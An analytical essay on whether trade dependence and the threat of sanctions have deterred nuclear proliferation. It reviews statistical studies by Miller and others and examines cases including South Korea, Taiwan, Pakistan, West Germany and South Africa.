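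Sanctions have also worked more often against friendly countries than hostile ones. They succeeded in 46 percent of the Hufbauer observations in which sender and target had been on cordial terms, 33 percent of the neutral ones and 19 percent of the hostile ones. In seven of the nine successes against hostile targets, the sender also used or threatened force. Friends tend to trade more with each other, but they also have an alliance to protect. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that a rival has an extra reason to hold out, because giving way once may invite further demands. Some of the apparent effect of trade may therefore be the effect of security dependence.

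### Threats that work leave fewer traces

Most of this evidence concerns sanctions that a sender actually imposed. Drezner argued in 2003 that such evidence understates the success of economic coercion, because senders impose sanctions mainly on governments that threats have failed to move. He found that many attempts at coercion ended at the threat stage, and that these won larger concessions than those in which the sender imposed sanctions.

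An invented example shows how far this selection effect can distort a success rate. Suppose 100 governments want to do something that other countries oppose. Sixty drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other forty go ahead, but twenty of them back down when threatened with sanctions. The opposing countries impose sanctions on the remaining twenty, and six give way.

The success rate of sanctions is 30 percent when only imposed sanctions are counted. It rises to 65 percent, or 26 of 40 cases, when threats are included, as they are in TIES. Yet economic pressure has stopped 86 of the 100 governments.

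Now suppose all 100 depend more heavily on trade. This time 75 drop the idea, and 17 of the other 25 back down when threatened. That leaves eight very determined governments under sanctions, and only one gives way. Pressure has now stopped 93 governments, but the success rate of imposed sanctions has fallen from 30 to 12.5 percent. So the weak link between trade and success in the datasets is compatible with trade strongly affecting what governments dare to do. If AI made governments less afraid of losing trade, more of the half-hearted ones would end up under sanctions, and the measured success rate might rise while deterrence weakened.

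Selection effects don't prove that hidden cases of successful deterrence exist. Many governments that never do what sanctions would punish never wanted to, and crediting economic pressure with their restraint would be as misleading as ignoring deterrence. The countries threatened with sanctions are also a selected group, since a sender may prefer to threaten those it expects to yield.

Potential targets also prepare for sanctions. Peez (2026) argues in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that Western sanctions are becoming less likely to succeed as potential targets move away from the dollar, while cooperation between the United States and Europe is declining steeply. The governments that end up under sanctions may therefore be the most determined and the best prepared. Measuring deterrence requires data on all the governments that might have acted, including those that never did.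 The political scientist Nicholas Miller took this approach to studying nuclear weapons programs.

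## Does trade dependence stop states from starting nuclear weapons programs?

Sanctions have rarely ended existing nuclear weapons programs. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that they have still slowed proliferation, because fear of sanctions has kept other governments from starting programs. Miller tested this by comparing the few governments that started programs with the many that never did. Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) develops the argument and adds case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran.

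In Miller's account, the threat of American sanctions deters a government only if it believes the threat and depends on the United States. For the first two decades of the nuclear age, governments had little reason to expect sanctions. American officials rarely threatened countries that wanted the bomb, and they considered helping France to get one. China's first nuclear test in 1964 and India's in 1974 made American officials fear that neighboring countries would follow. From 1976, Congress passed laws that required penalties, the first of which barred most American aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment technology without full international safeguards. Presidents later made exceptions for Pakistan and India, but a government considering a weapons program could no longer assume that the United States would ignore it.

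Miller defines dependence by a state's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it receives from Washington, and the American troops stationed on its territory. A dependent state has more to lose from a break with Washington. Miller also expects it to be more receptive to the norms that the United States promotes.

The test covers countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In outline, it estimates

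log-odds of starting a program = a + b·D + c·L + d·(D × L) + other factors

where D is dependence on the United States and L is 0 up to 1976 and 1 afterwards. The effect of dependence is b before the laws and b + d after them. If Miller is right, d is negative. This design deals with many rival explanations at once. Perhaps dependent states are simply richer, or friendlier to the United States, and so less interested in the bomb. But that should have held them back before 1976 as well, and it would show up in b. A rival explanation for d has to involve something that changed at about the same time as American law and affected dependent states more than others.

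Miller found, as expected, that since the late 1970s states that depend more on the United States have been less likely to start programs. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) goes further and concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions "largely accounts" for the decline in proliferation over time. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from Miller's time on the faculty, nearly a dozen countries started programs between 1960 and 1980, and after that only Iran and Iraq did. A list compiled by the political scientist Christopher Way, which Miller used in later work, adds Syria in 2000. None of these three countries depended much on the United States.

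### Why imposed sanctions usually fail

Once a program had started, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Miller expects a low rate because the threat of sanctions has already deterred most of the governments that sanctions would hurt badly.

Imposed sanctions should then work only when they surprise the target. A government may have started its program before the threat of sanctions became credible, which is how Miller explains why South Korea and Taiwan backed down. Or the sanctions may do more damage than the government expected, for example because many countries join in. Miller puts Iraq and Iran in this second group, though Iran's retreat was temporary and not everyone would count it as a success.

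The success rate would be just as low if no state feared sanctions, so the evidence for deterrence must come from comparing dependent and insulated states. More recent experience fits that comparison but adds little to it. Highsmith (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that most of what the United States has learned about nuclear sanctions in recent decades comes from Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The United States has rarely had to show what it would do to a close ally.

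In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has weakened its threat of sanctions by punishing states that had shown restraint. It kept severe sanctions on Iraq after Iraq dismantled its weapons programs, and it backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's government eight years after Libya gave up its weapons programs. In the deterrence rule set out earlier, this raises q, the chance that a state faces sanctions even if it shows restraint.

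### Trade as a restraint without threats

Other researchers have studied openness to the world economy in general, which may restrain a government even if nobody threatens it. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way distinguished between exploring the weapons option, pursuing it, and acquiring a weapon. Exploring means seriously considering the bomb, while pursuing it requires an important step, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials or developing technology with no other use. They found that states poorly integrated into the world economy were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, as were states with military rivals, states without a great power's protection, and states with more industrial capacity.

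Their measure is broader than Miller's. Austria in the 1980s was very open to trade but traded mostly with its European neighbors, so it would score high on openness and low on dependence on the United States. If openness matters in itself, American law can't be the whole explanation.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that states were more likely to have nuclear weapons programs if they faced security threats and had what a program needs, such as uranium deposits, chemical engineers and enough electricity. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to have programs. Jo and Gartzke did not test whether trade mattered, so their results are not evidence against it, but the factors they did test account for much of the pattern.

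Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) explains why economic openness might matter by comparing East Asia, where most governments gave up or never sought nuclear weapons, with the Middle East, where several pursued them. Some rulers stay in power by delivering growth through exports and foreign investment. For them, a weapons program would frighten investors, alarm neighbors and strengthen rivals at home who want a more closed economy. Rulers who rely on protected industries, state companies and the army have less to lose, and a confrontation with other countries may even help them.

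On this account, domestic export industries restrain a government from seeking nuclear weapons. If AI and robots could deliver the same growth without foreign customers, the coalition that favors restraint might lose its economic base. But trade and nuclear restraint may share a cause. A leader who wants a calm region and good relations abroad will tend both to open the economy and to avoid the bomb. If that outlook restrains the country, trade could shrink without making the leader more interested in nuclear weapons. Solingen's comparison can't fully separate these explanations, because the same coalitions choose both the trade policy and the nuclear policy.

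Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) challenges the common view that power reactors bring countries closer to the bomb. Reactors provide trained engineers and material that a weapons program could use, but they also attract inspectors and spies. They make sanctions more damaging too, because most reactors run on imported fuel and foreign equipment. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

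Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for a country without one. If reactors under construction are also counted, the chance was higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent. But countries that build reactors tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for that, the odds of starting a weapons program were 1.4 times as high with a nuclear energy program, a small and statistically insignificant difference, and about 7 times as high with an industrial base.

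Miller takes this as a sign that the political restraints offset the technical help. It could also mean that neither has much effect. If Miller is right, a country that became self-sufficient by learning to build its own reactors and enrich its own fuel would gain the technical help without the vulnerability. It would still attract attention, since inspectors and intelligence agencies watch enrichment most closely.

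### What else changed in the 1970s?

In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), four scholars reviewed Miller's book and Miller replied. All four admired the book, and most accepted that sanctions had mattered. Several of their objections concern other changes that could have caused the same decline.

Julia Macdonald and Jayita Sarkar both pointed to supplier controls. The group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in the mid-1970s, just as Congress was passing its laws. If enrichment and reprocessing plants became harder to buy (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel), governments may have given up because they couldn't get the technology, whatever they thought of sanctions. Such denial of technology would have little to do with a state's wider trade dependence.

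Miller replied that supplier controls can't explain which countries stopped starting weapons programs. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s, while several others have. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the suppliers' group, so its rules should have hindered American allies as much as everyone else. This is a good answer about the difference between allies and other states, but a weaker one about the overall decline in new programs. Miller's own evidence suggests that the controls eventually had some effect. Before 1980, European allies of the United States exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Pakistan and Iraq. After 1980, there is no clear case of a European government doing so. American pressure on those exporters was part of the reason, which makes the two explanations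 even harder to separate.

Sarkar also doubted that the United States had enough power over its allies in the 1970s to frighten them. The American economy was in trouble, and the United States needed Western Europe and Japan to help manage the world economy. It overlooked Pakistan's program while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Miller answered that American pressure had nevertheless derailed the South Korean and Taiwanese programs and pushed France and West Germany toward stricter export policies. Both can be right, because the United States could carry out a threat against a small, exposed partner with little harm to itself, while carrying out one against Japan or West Germany would have done serious damage to both sides.

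Matthew Fuhrmann raised the issue of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. A variable that marks the years after 1976 might pick up the treaty's influence as well as that of American law. Adding a second marker for the years from 1970 would hardly help separate the two effects, because in data that run from 1950 to 2000 the markers would differ only in the seven years from 1970 to 1976.

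Miller had already included treaty membership in one version of the analysis, and both membership and dependence significantly reduced the odds of starting a program. This accounts for a state's own decision to join, but not for any effect the treaty's existence had on all states. The best available evidence on that effect comes from the seven years. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs during that period, so the treaty alone did not stop proliferation. But it may have needed more time to work, since it was new and countries including West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil had not yet ratified it.

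Andrew Coe argued that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. According to Coe and Jane Vaynman, each superpower knew that if it let its friends have nuclear weapons, the other would do the same. Both would lose influence and neither would gain much, so they cooperated to stop everyone. Miller disputes this history of American policy, and most of his exchange with Coe is about whether the French or the Chinese bomb changed minds in Washington. If the Soviet Union held back its own allies, American sanctions deserve less credit for the worldwide decline. But those allies hardly depended on the United States, so their restraint would make dependence on it look less important in Miller's comparison than it really was.

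Coe also objected that rewards should work as well as penalties, since raising the value of restraint has the same effect as lowering the value of a program. Coe argued that rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whatever they did. Miller agreed that rewards can help and said they had helped with Iran.

More fundamentally, outsiders can seldom see why a government held back. Macdonald noted that Miller mostly infers a threat's credibility from whether the target complied. But a government might believe a threat and defy it anyway, perhaps because it expects its protector to abandon it regardless or thinks it can keep the program secret. Miller conceded that more documents from the target governments would have improved the book.

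### Very few programs

All of these statistics rest on a small number of events, so one case can change a result. The percentages in Miller's study of nuclear energy imply that only 15 weapons programs began between 1954 and 2000, in about 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year). In the simplest version of that study, countries with reactors working or under construction had 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons program, with a p-value of 0.09 (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). When Miller dropped Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began, the ratio fell to 2.1 and the p-value rose to 0.26.

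The same problem affects the claim about dependence. Suppose that 40 states depended heavily on the United States from 1977 to 2000, or 960 country-years in total. If each had a 0.4 percent chance of starting a program in any year, one would expect about four programs, and the chance of seeing none would be 2 percent. Seeing none would then be fairly strong evidence that something was holding them back. But at 0.24 percent, the average rate for all countries in Miller's data, the chance of seeing none is 10 percent. And if one of the 40 had a secret program that researchers missed, the chance of there being no more than that one would be 10 percent even at the higher rate.

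Researchers also disagree about which programs existed. Way lists Australia and Egypt as having pursued nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke count neither, because they regard Australia's work as part of a British project and think Egypt's ambitions never became a real program. Australia is an American ally, so removing it leaves one fewer program among friendly states before 1976 and makes the later change look smaller. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan criticized the whole field on such grounds in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009). Governments hide these programs, and the dates researchers assign to them are often guesses.

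Nuclear proliferation has few cases and many possible causes, so it is easy to find a variable that appears to matter. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested the more than thirty factors that earlier studies had reported as significant. He found that few of them held up across different models or helped much in predicting cases not used to build the models. This should lower confidence in Singh and Way's result on openness, which came from this kind of study. Miller's argument is somewhat less vulnerable because it makes a specific prediction about which states would stop and when, and case studies give it some independent support, but it still covers only a handful of countries.

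### How much of this is trade?

Miller's measure of dependence combines trade with aid and troops, which often come from the same patron, so even if Miller is right about dependence, the result doesn't isolate the effect of trade. Bell (2023) similarly traces American success to military and economic power, leadership in civilian nuclear energy, and political consensus at home.

The threat also seems to have concerned aid more than trade. The thesis describes it as a threat to cut off "economic and military support", and the 1976 law was about aid. A government that feared losing weapons deliveries, loans and reactor fuel might have been confident that it could keep selling shirts and televisions to Americans. More trade with the United States may still have made governments cautious, since sanctions can spread, but the measured effect of dependence could come mostly or entirely from other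 parts of the relationship.

Neutral countries provide the closest thing to a clean test of whether trade by itself restrains governments, because they traded heavily with the West but had no American alliance or troops. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland all at least began to build power reactors, and none went on to pursue the bomb, although Sweden and Switzerland seriously considered it. Four countries are too few to show that trade was the reason, and their restraint could also be explained by their prosperity, their membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and their hope of Western help in a war.

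Singh and Way provide the best statistical evidence on trade itself, because they allowed for rivals and protectors separately. Solingen provides the most convincing reason to believe that trade restrains states. Together, their work makes it likely that trade accounts for some of the restraint, and probably more of it in countries that no great power protects. None of these studies gives a percentage. In the calculation at the start, the loss of restraint depends on trade's share of past restraint, and a tenth would fit the evidence about as well as a quarter. A half is hard to defend, because trade would then have to matter as much as aid, troops, alliances, supplier controls, the treaty and a lack of interest in the bomb combined.

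## What made South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan respond differently to pressure?

Records of individual disputes can sometimes separate the effects of trade, aid and troops, because they show what American officials threatened to withdraw and how the other government responded. In the 1970s South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan all relied on American help and tried to buy equipment for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea gave up its order, Taiwan promised to stop but kept working quietly until 1988, and Pakistan built nuclear weapons.

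### South Korea and the French plant

South Korean President Park Chung-hee wanted a nuclear option because he doubted American protection. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) traces the doubt to 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Park started a secret weapons program, Project 890, and the fall of South Vietnam in the spring of 1975 gave him more reason to continue it. That June he told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

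The program needed plutonium, and in April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French company for a small reprocessing plant. South Korean officials called the plant a training laboratory. American officials replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The South Korean ambassador in Washington conceded that this point was "devastating."

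The first American threat was financial. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* (Lodal and Elliott), a 1975 memo from White House staff to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, describes a plan to warn Seoul that the reprocessing plant could cost it a $249 million American government loan for its second power reactor, Kori-2. The loan equaled about 1 percent of South Korea's national output that year, but losing it would have cost much less than that because South Korea would have had to repay it. A delay to the reactor would have hurt, though, because South Korea was still paying for the 1973 rise in oil prices.

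The threat failed at first. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, delivered it in September 1975, and in October South Korea's acting foreign minister told him that canceling the contract was impossible. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a November memo by two of Kissinger's senior advisers, suggests why. The South Koreans seemed to think that the United States was bluffing and that they could buy reactors elsewhere. French salesmen had just visited Seoul to discuss selling two. Habib and Lord recommended a firmer warning about the loan and future nuclear cooperation, but they ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship. None of the penalties they listed affected South Korea's ordinary exports.

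By December the Americans were hinting that South Korea could lose more than nuclear help. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a telegram to Sneider, said the question for Park was whether to risk the two countries' "mutuality of interest" as well. South Korea canceled the contract in January 1976. Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. In May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that pursuing nuclear weapons would lead Washington to review the entire relationship, including security and economic ties, according to the journalist Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*.

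### Why did Park give way?

Park had already defied the threat to the loan for months, which suggests it was not the main reason. The new factors in December were the hint about the wider relationship and, at about the same time, a change in French behavior. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, argue that South Korea abandoned the deal when it became clear that France would not carry it out. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American missile and nuclear technology and was ready to lose the sale, but French officials who favored nuclear exports would have fought an open cancellation. So he delayed his approval and asked the Americans to make South Korea withdraw. In mid-December the French supplier told a South Korean official that Giscard was holding up the project because he doubted its peaceful purpose.

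If Choi and Lee are right, denial produced much of the effect that others have credited to punishment. The French and South Korean records make it harder to defend Robert Pape's judgment that this case was a success for economic sanctions. They also show that Park was bargaining. His government had signaled before January that it might give up the plant in return for concessions, and it held out partly to get more nuclear help and firmer security guarantees.

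Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976, most of a year after the French contract ended. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) uses a 1978 CIA study to explain why. The Americans had told top officials directly that the program threatened the alliance. The warhead team of about fifty scientists and technicians had also made little progress, and the CIA thought that this and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb had strongly influenced Park. Hayes and Moon give most weight to American reassurance. The two countries had revised their war plan in 1975, and after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976, the United States sent bombers and warships to Korea in a show of force that exceeded Park's expectations.

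South Korean interest in the bomb revived when American reassurance weakened. In January 1977, President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and an infantry division, and South Korea resumed its missile work that September. South Korean researchers still wanted to keep a nuclear option open, but by June 1978 the CIA could find no evidence that anyone was designing a weapon. The agency expected South Korea's future decisions to depend above all on how reliable the American commitment looked and how imminent the North Korean threat seemed.

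Canada's reactor sale is the best evidence that commercial pressure could move Park by itself, because Canada had no security guarantee to withdraw. It insisted that South Korea ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it would sell the country a power reactor. South Korea did so in the spring of 1975, and Canadian diplomats told the Americans that Park had agreed largely because of the reactor. But ratification was a smaller concession than giving up the French plant. Burr thinks Park may have hoped to develop parts of a weapons capability in secret while staying in the treaty.

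### Taiwan's repeated retreats

Taiwan's government feared invasion by China and, after Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, abandonment by Washington. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) attributes the government's interest in the bomb to "an acute sense of vulnerability". Taiwan already had a Canadian research reactor of the same general type as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, and it looked for reprocessing equipment abroad.

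American officials confronted Premier Chiang Ching-kuo in 1976, 1977 and 1978 (Burr, 2007). Chiang promised in 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. The next year Washington demanded that Taiwan stop related research and temporarily shut down the Canadian reactor, and threatened to end nuclear cooperation if it refused. Taiwan accepted, but American officials returned in 1978 because they suspected other secret work. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* stresses that even this dependent ally left Washington unsure whether it had really stopped.

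The American threat to end nuclear cooperation was much more serious for Taiwan than the threat to the Kori-2 loan was for South Korea. American firms supplied all six of Taiwan's power reactors, which generated about half of its electricity by the mid-1980s, and Taiwan relied on the United States for enriched fuel. The United States also bought nearly half of Taiwan's exports in those years. Taiwan therefore had a lot to lose from an economic break, although the recorded American threats concerned nuclear cooperation and the broader relationship, not a trade embargo.

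The American defense treaty with Taiwan lapsed at the start of 1980, a year after Washington recognized Beijing. Washington was still able to shut down Taiwan's nuclear program eight years later, which suggests that the treaty was not the only restraint. Taiwan had kept working after the treaty lapsed, and David Albright and Andrea Stricker conclude in *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (2018) that it aimed to be able to build weapons at short notice. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the program and a CIA informant, left for the United States, and President Chiang died. Within weeks Washington pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, into closing the research reactor and dismantling the remaining sensitive work.

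Taiwan offers the strongest evidence of the three that economic pressure works, because it yielded in 1988 without a formal alliance to protect. But it still depended on American protection, since it bought its most important weapons from the United States and hoped for American help in a war. Its long record of evasion also shows that dependence alone was not enough. The United States had to know what Taiwan was doing, and in 1988 it learned this from a spy.

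### Pakistan's aid, cut and restored

Pakistan started from a worse position than South Korea or Taiwan. India had helped split Pakistan in two in the 1971 war and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan had joined American-led alliances in the 1950s, but no American troops guarded its border, and the United States had cut off its arms supplies during its 1965 war with India. Washington therefore had little protection that it could threaten to withdraw.

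Like South Korea, Pakistan had ordered a French reprocessing plant. The State Department compared the two sales in 1975 and judged that South Korea's covert program and location called for a stronger effort to stop the sale to South Korea. In September 1977 the United States suspended new development aid to Pakistan over the plant. France withdrew from the deal in 1978 and the aid resumed, but Pakistan was already building centrifuges at Kahuta to enrich uranium. The engineer A. Q. Khan had brought designs and suppliers' names for them from the Netherlands. Losing the French plant stopped South Korea because, unlike Pakistan, it had no comparable second route to the bomb.

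The United States cut off aid to Pakistan again in April 1979 because of the enrichment work. That December the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Hal Brands, in his review in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), quotes Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, as saying of the nuclear dispute, "we will now set that aside for the time being." Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts." In 1981 Congress waived the sanctions for six years, and the Reagan administration promised $3.2 billion.

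From 1985, the Pressler Amendment made US aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1989, despite growing evidence of Pakistan's progress. In October 1990, with the Soviet army gone from Afghanistan, George H. W. Bush declined to certify. Pakistan lost more than $500 million a year in planned aid, worth about 1.4 percent of its national output, and did not receive F-16 fighters it had already begun paying for. Under the simple deterrence rule used earlier, a government that valued the bomb at even 2 percent of national income would have accepted the loss of aid. By then Pakistan could probably build a weapon, so complying would have meant giving up a capability it already had.

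The waivers also weakened later threats. Zia had seen the Americans drop their objections when they needed him, and officials who saw this had good reason to doubt that any cut-off would last. American pressure still had some effect. According to Julia Macdonald's review, also in Maddux and Macdonald, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller show that when prevention failed, Washington turned to persuading Pakistan, Israel and South Africa to hide their weapons and not test them. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, two weeks after India's second round of tests. Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate how firmly Washington opposed the program in the 1980s, and Brown's remark supports that suspicion.

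### West Germany as a check

Economic threats played little part in West Germany. By the 1960s it had the largest economy in Western Europe and made most kinds of industrial goods itself. It also hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and, with American consent, could use American nuclear weapons in a war. Its leaders were still interested in having nuclear weapons of their own.

Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), argues that an ally in danger can never be sure its protector will stay, so protection alone does not stop it from wanting a bomb. The protector has to threaten to leave if the ally builds one and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's army. On this account, West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because American governments made both the threat and the promise.

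Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the German evidence convincing. Gerzhoy counts 12 American clients out of 27 that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, which is hard to explain if reassurance is enough to prevent proliferation. But Miller notes that the theory is vague about which promises are necessary. Troops and consultation may not have been enough for West Germany, because it showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons after the Johnson administration dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force. Miller also asks why allies start programs if they can foresee the threats, and suggests that West Germany may not have expected such harsh pressure in those years.

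### Would self-sufficiency have changed the outcome?

In South Korea, American officials tried to keep economic and security pressure separate, but it is doubtful that they could. Lodal and Elliott complained that the State Department's plan assumed the defense relationship could be "decoupled" from the dispute. A government that relies on one country for both reactors and soldiers will wonder whether losing a loan means it might lose the soldiers too. Park may have valued the loan partly as a sign of American intentions. If so, a small economic penalty could have worked by making him fear a much larger military one.

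If South Korea in 1975 had been able to build and finance its own power reactors but still needed American troops, the loan threat would have been empty, and Canada would have had less influence over whether it ratified the treaty. South Korea might also have built its own reprocessing plant, so French hesitation would have mattered less. It would probably have taken the program further before giving way. But the warning that the program endangered the alliance would have been just as serious, and West Germany's restraint suggests that a rich industrial country could find such a warning decisive. Cleary reaches a similar view of American diplomacy in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, arguing that leaders are most likely to give up the technology if they see their relationship with Washington as strategically vital and think the technology would endanger it.

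Pakistan was far poorer than West Germany and badly needed foreign money, yet it resisted pressure. The countries' responses therefore follow their security dependence more closely than their economic need. This conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases, and Taiwan fits it less well than the others. The imagined South Korea also complicates it, because a country able to make its own reactors could probably make more of its own weapons too, and over time it might need American troops less.

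### South Korea's choice now

South Korea has since come to resemble that imagined country. It builds power reactors at home and exports them, and its income per person is among the highest in Asia. In 2017, Burr cited estimates that it could produce a testable nuclear device in six to 18 months. In November 2025, the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, half a century after it fought to keep a small reprocessing plant out of the country.

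But South Korea still depends heavily on trade. Its exports equal more than 40 percent of its GDP, and it imports over 90 percent of its energy. Reactors supply about 30 percent of its electricity and run on uranium enriched abroad. If it tested a weapon, American law would require an end to most aid, arms sales and government credit, and foreign suppliers would probably stop selling it reactor fuel. Closing the American market to South Korean cars or memory chips would take a further decision, which American firms that depend on those chips would oppose.

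South Korea has already defied economic pressure over its defense. When it accepted an American missile-defense battery in 2016, China, its largest trading partner, stopped group tours and forced most of the Lotte company's Chinese stores to close. South Korea kept the battery, although it told Beijing in 2017 that it was not considering more. But the penalties were limited, and the United States supported South Korea. A nuclear program could turn both China and the United States, its second-largest trading partner, against it.

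South Korea's political debate over nuclear weapons is largely about its alliance with the United States. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States agreed to consult it more closely on nuclear planning. This exchange was much like the one Gerzhoy describes. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, rejects an independent arsenal because he believes South Korea could not withstand the resulting sanctions and isolation. Tariffs complicate this argument, because a country that loses trade even when it complies has less to fear from sanctions. In 2025 Washington imposed a 15 percent tariff on most South Korean goods even after Seoul had promised $350 billion in investment.

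The South Korean public is much more supportive of acquiring nuclear weapons than the government is. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found that 76 percent of South Koreans supported an independent arsenal. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, only 34 percent of South Korean specialists were in favor.

Surveys that mention the costs of a South Korean bomb give conflicting results about public support for one. The Korea Institute for National Unification, a government research institute, found 60 percent support in 2023, but the figure fell below 40 percent when interviewers raised consequences such as economic sanctions or the end of the alliance with the United States. A 2022 survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71 percent support, and most supporters kept their view when asked about likely penalties. The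 wording may explain part of the difference, since people are more likely to reconsider when a question names a specific loss. Neither survey shows how people would react to real shortages or layoffs. The effects of American reassurance are also uncertain. In an experiment published in 2020, the political scientist Lauren Sukin found that a more credible American nuclear guarantee could increase support for a South Korean bomb, apparently because some people feared that the United States would use its weapons too readily.

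The unification institute has also asked South Koreans to choose between American troops and nuclear weapons of their own. In 2023 about half chose the troops and a third chose the weapons. A year later, 45 percent chose the weapons and 40 percent chose the troops. South Korea's dependence on trade had hardly changed, so something else must have changed their views.

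## How have sanctions fared against South Africa, North Korea and Iran?

South Korea and Taiwan yielded to pressure from the United States, which protected them. South Africa, North Korea and Iran had no such protection to lose, so their records are better evidence of what economic pressure does on its own. South Africa built six nuclear weapons under embargo and later dismantled them. North Korea built nuclear weapons and kept them. Iran has enriched uranium close to weapons grade but, as far as outsiders know, has not built a bomb.

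### South Africa's arsenal

South Africa mines uranium alongside its gold. By the early 1970s its engineers had developed their own enrichment process, which spins uranium gas through stationary tubes. The process uses far more electricity than centrifuges do, but the country had plenty of cheap coal. A pilot plant near Pretoria was producing highly enriched uranium by 1978. South Africa's bombs used the simplest known design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of uranium into another.

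Other governments tried to stop the program. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Soviet and Western pressure led South Africa to abandon the test. That November the UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. The United States had already stopped sending fuel for South Africa's research reactor, and it later withheld fuel for two power reactors that a French firm was building at Koeberg. South Africa bought replacement fuel through brokers in Europe and began to make its own.

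Denial could do little more, because the weapons program needed so few things from abroad. The program was also cheap: President F. W. de Klerk later put its total cost at about 800 million rand over more than a decade. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation in the 1990s, argued in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1995) that the US fuel cut-off had backfired because it left South Africa with little nuclear trade to lose. Stumpf was defending an institution that had helped to build the bombs, but his point is sound, because a government can't threaten to cut off trade that it has already cut off.

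Broader economic pressure came later and was aimed at apartheid. In 1985 American banks refused to renew short-term loans, and South Africa suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. The next year Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to ban new investment and imports of South African coal, steel and farm products. South Africa softened the effect with substitutes such as oil made from coal. Armscor, the state arms company, finished most of the bombs between 1987 and 1989, when the sanctions were at their harshest.

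### Why did South Africa give up its bombs?

De Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the end of the program. South Africa dismantled the weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991, and admitted in March 1993 that it had built them. De Klerk gave mainly security reasons for the decision. The Cold War was ending, and under a December 1988 agreement, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Namibia was becoming independent. He told parliament that the deterrent had become "superfluous" and was also an obstacle to better foreign relations.

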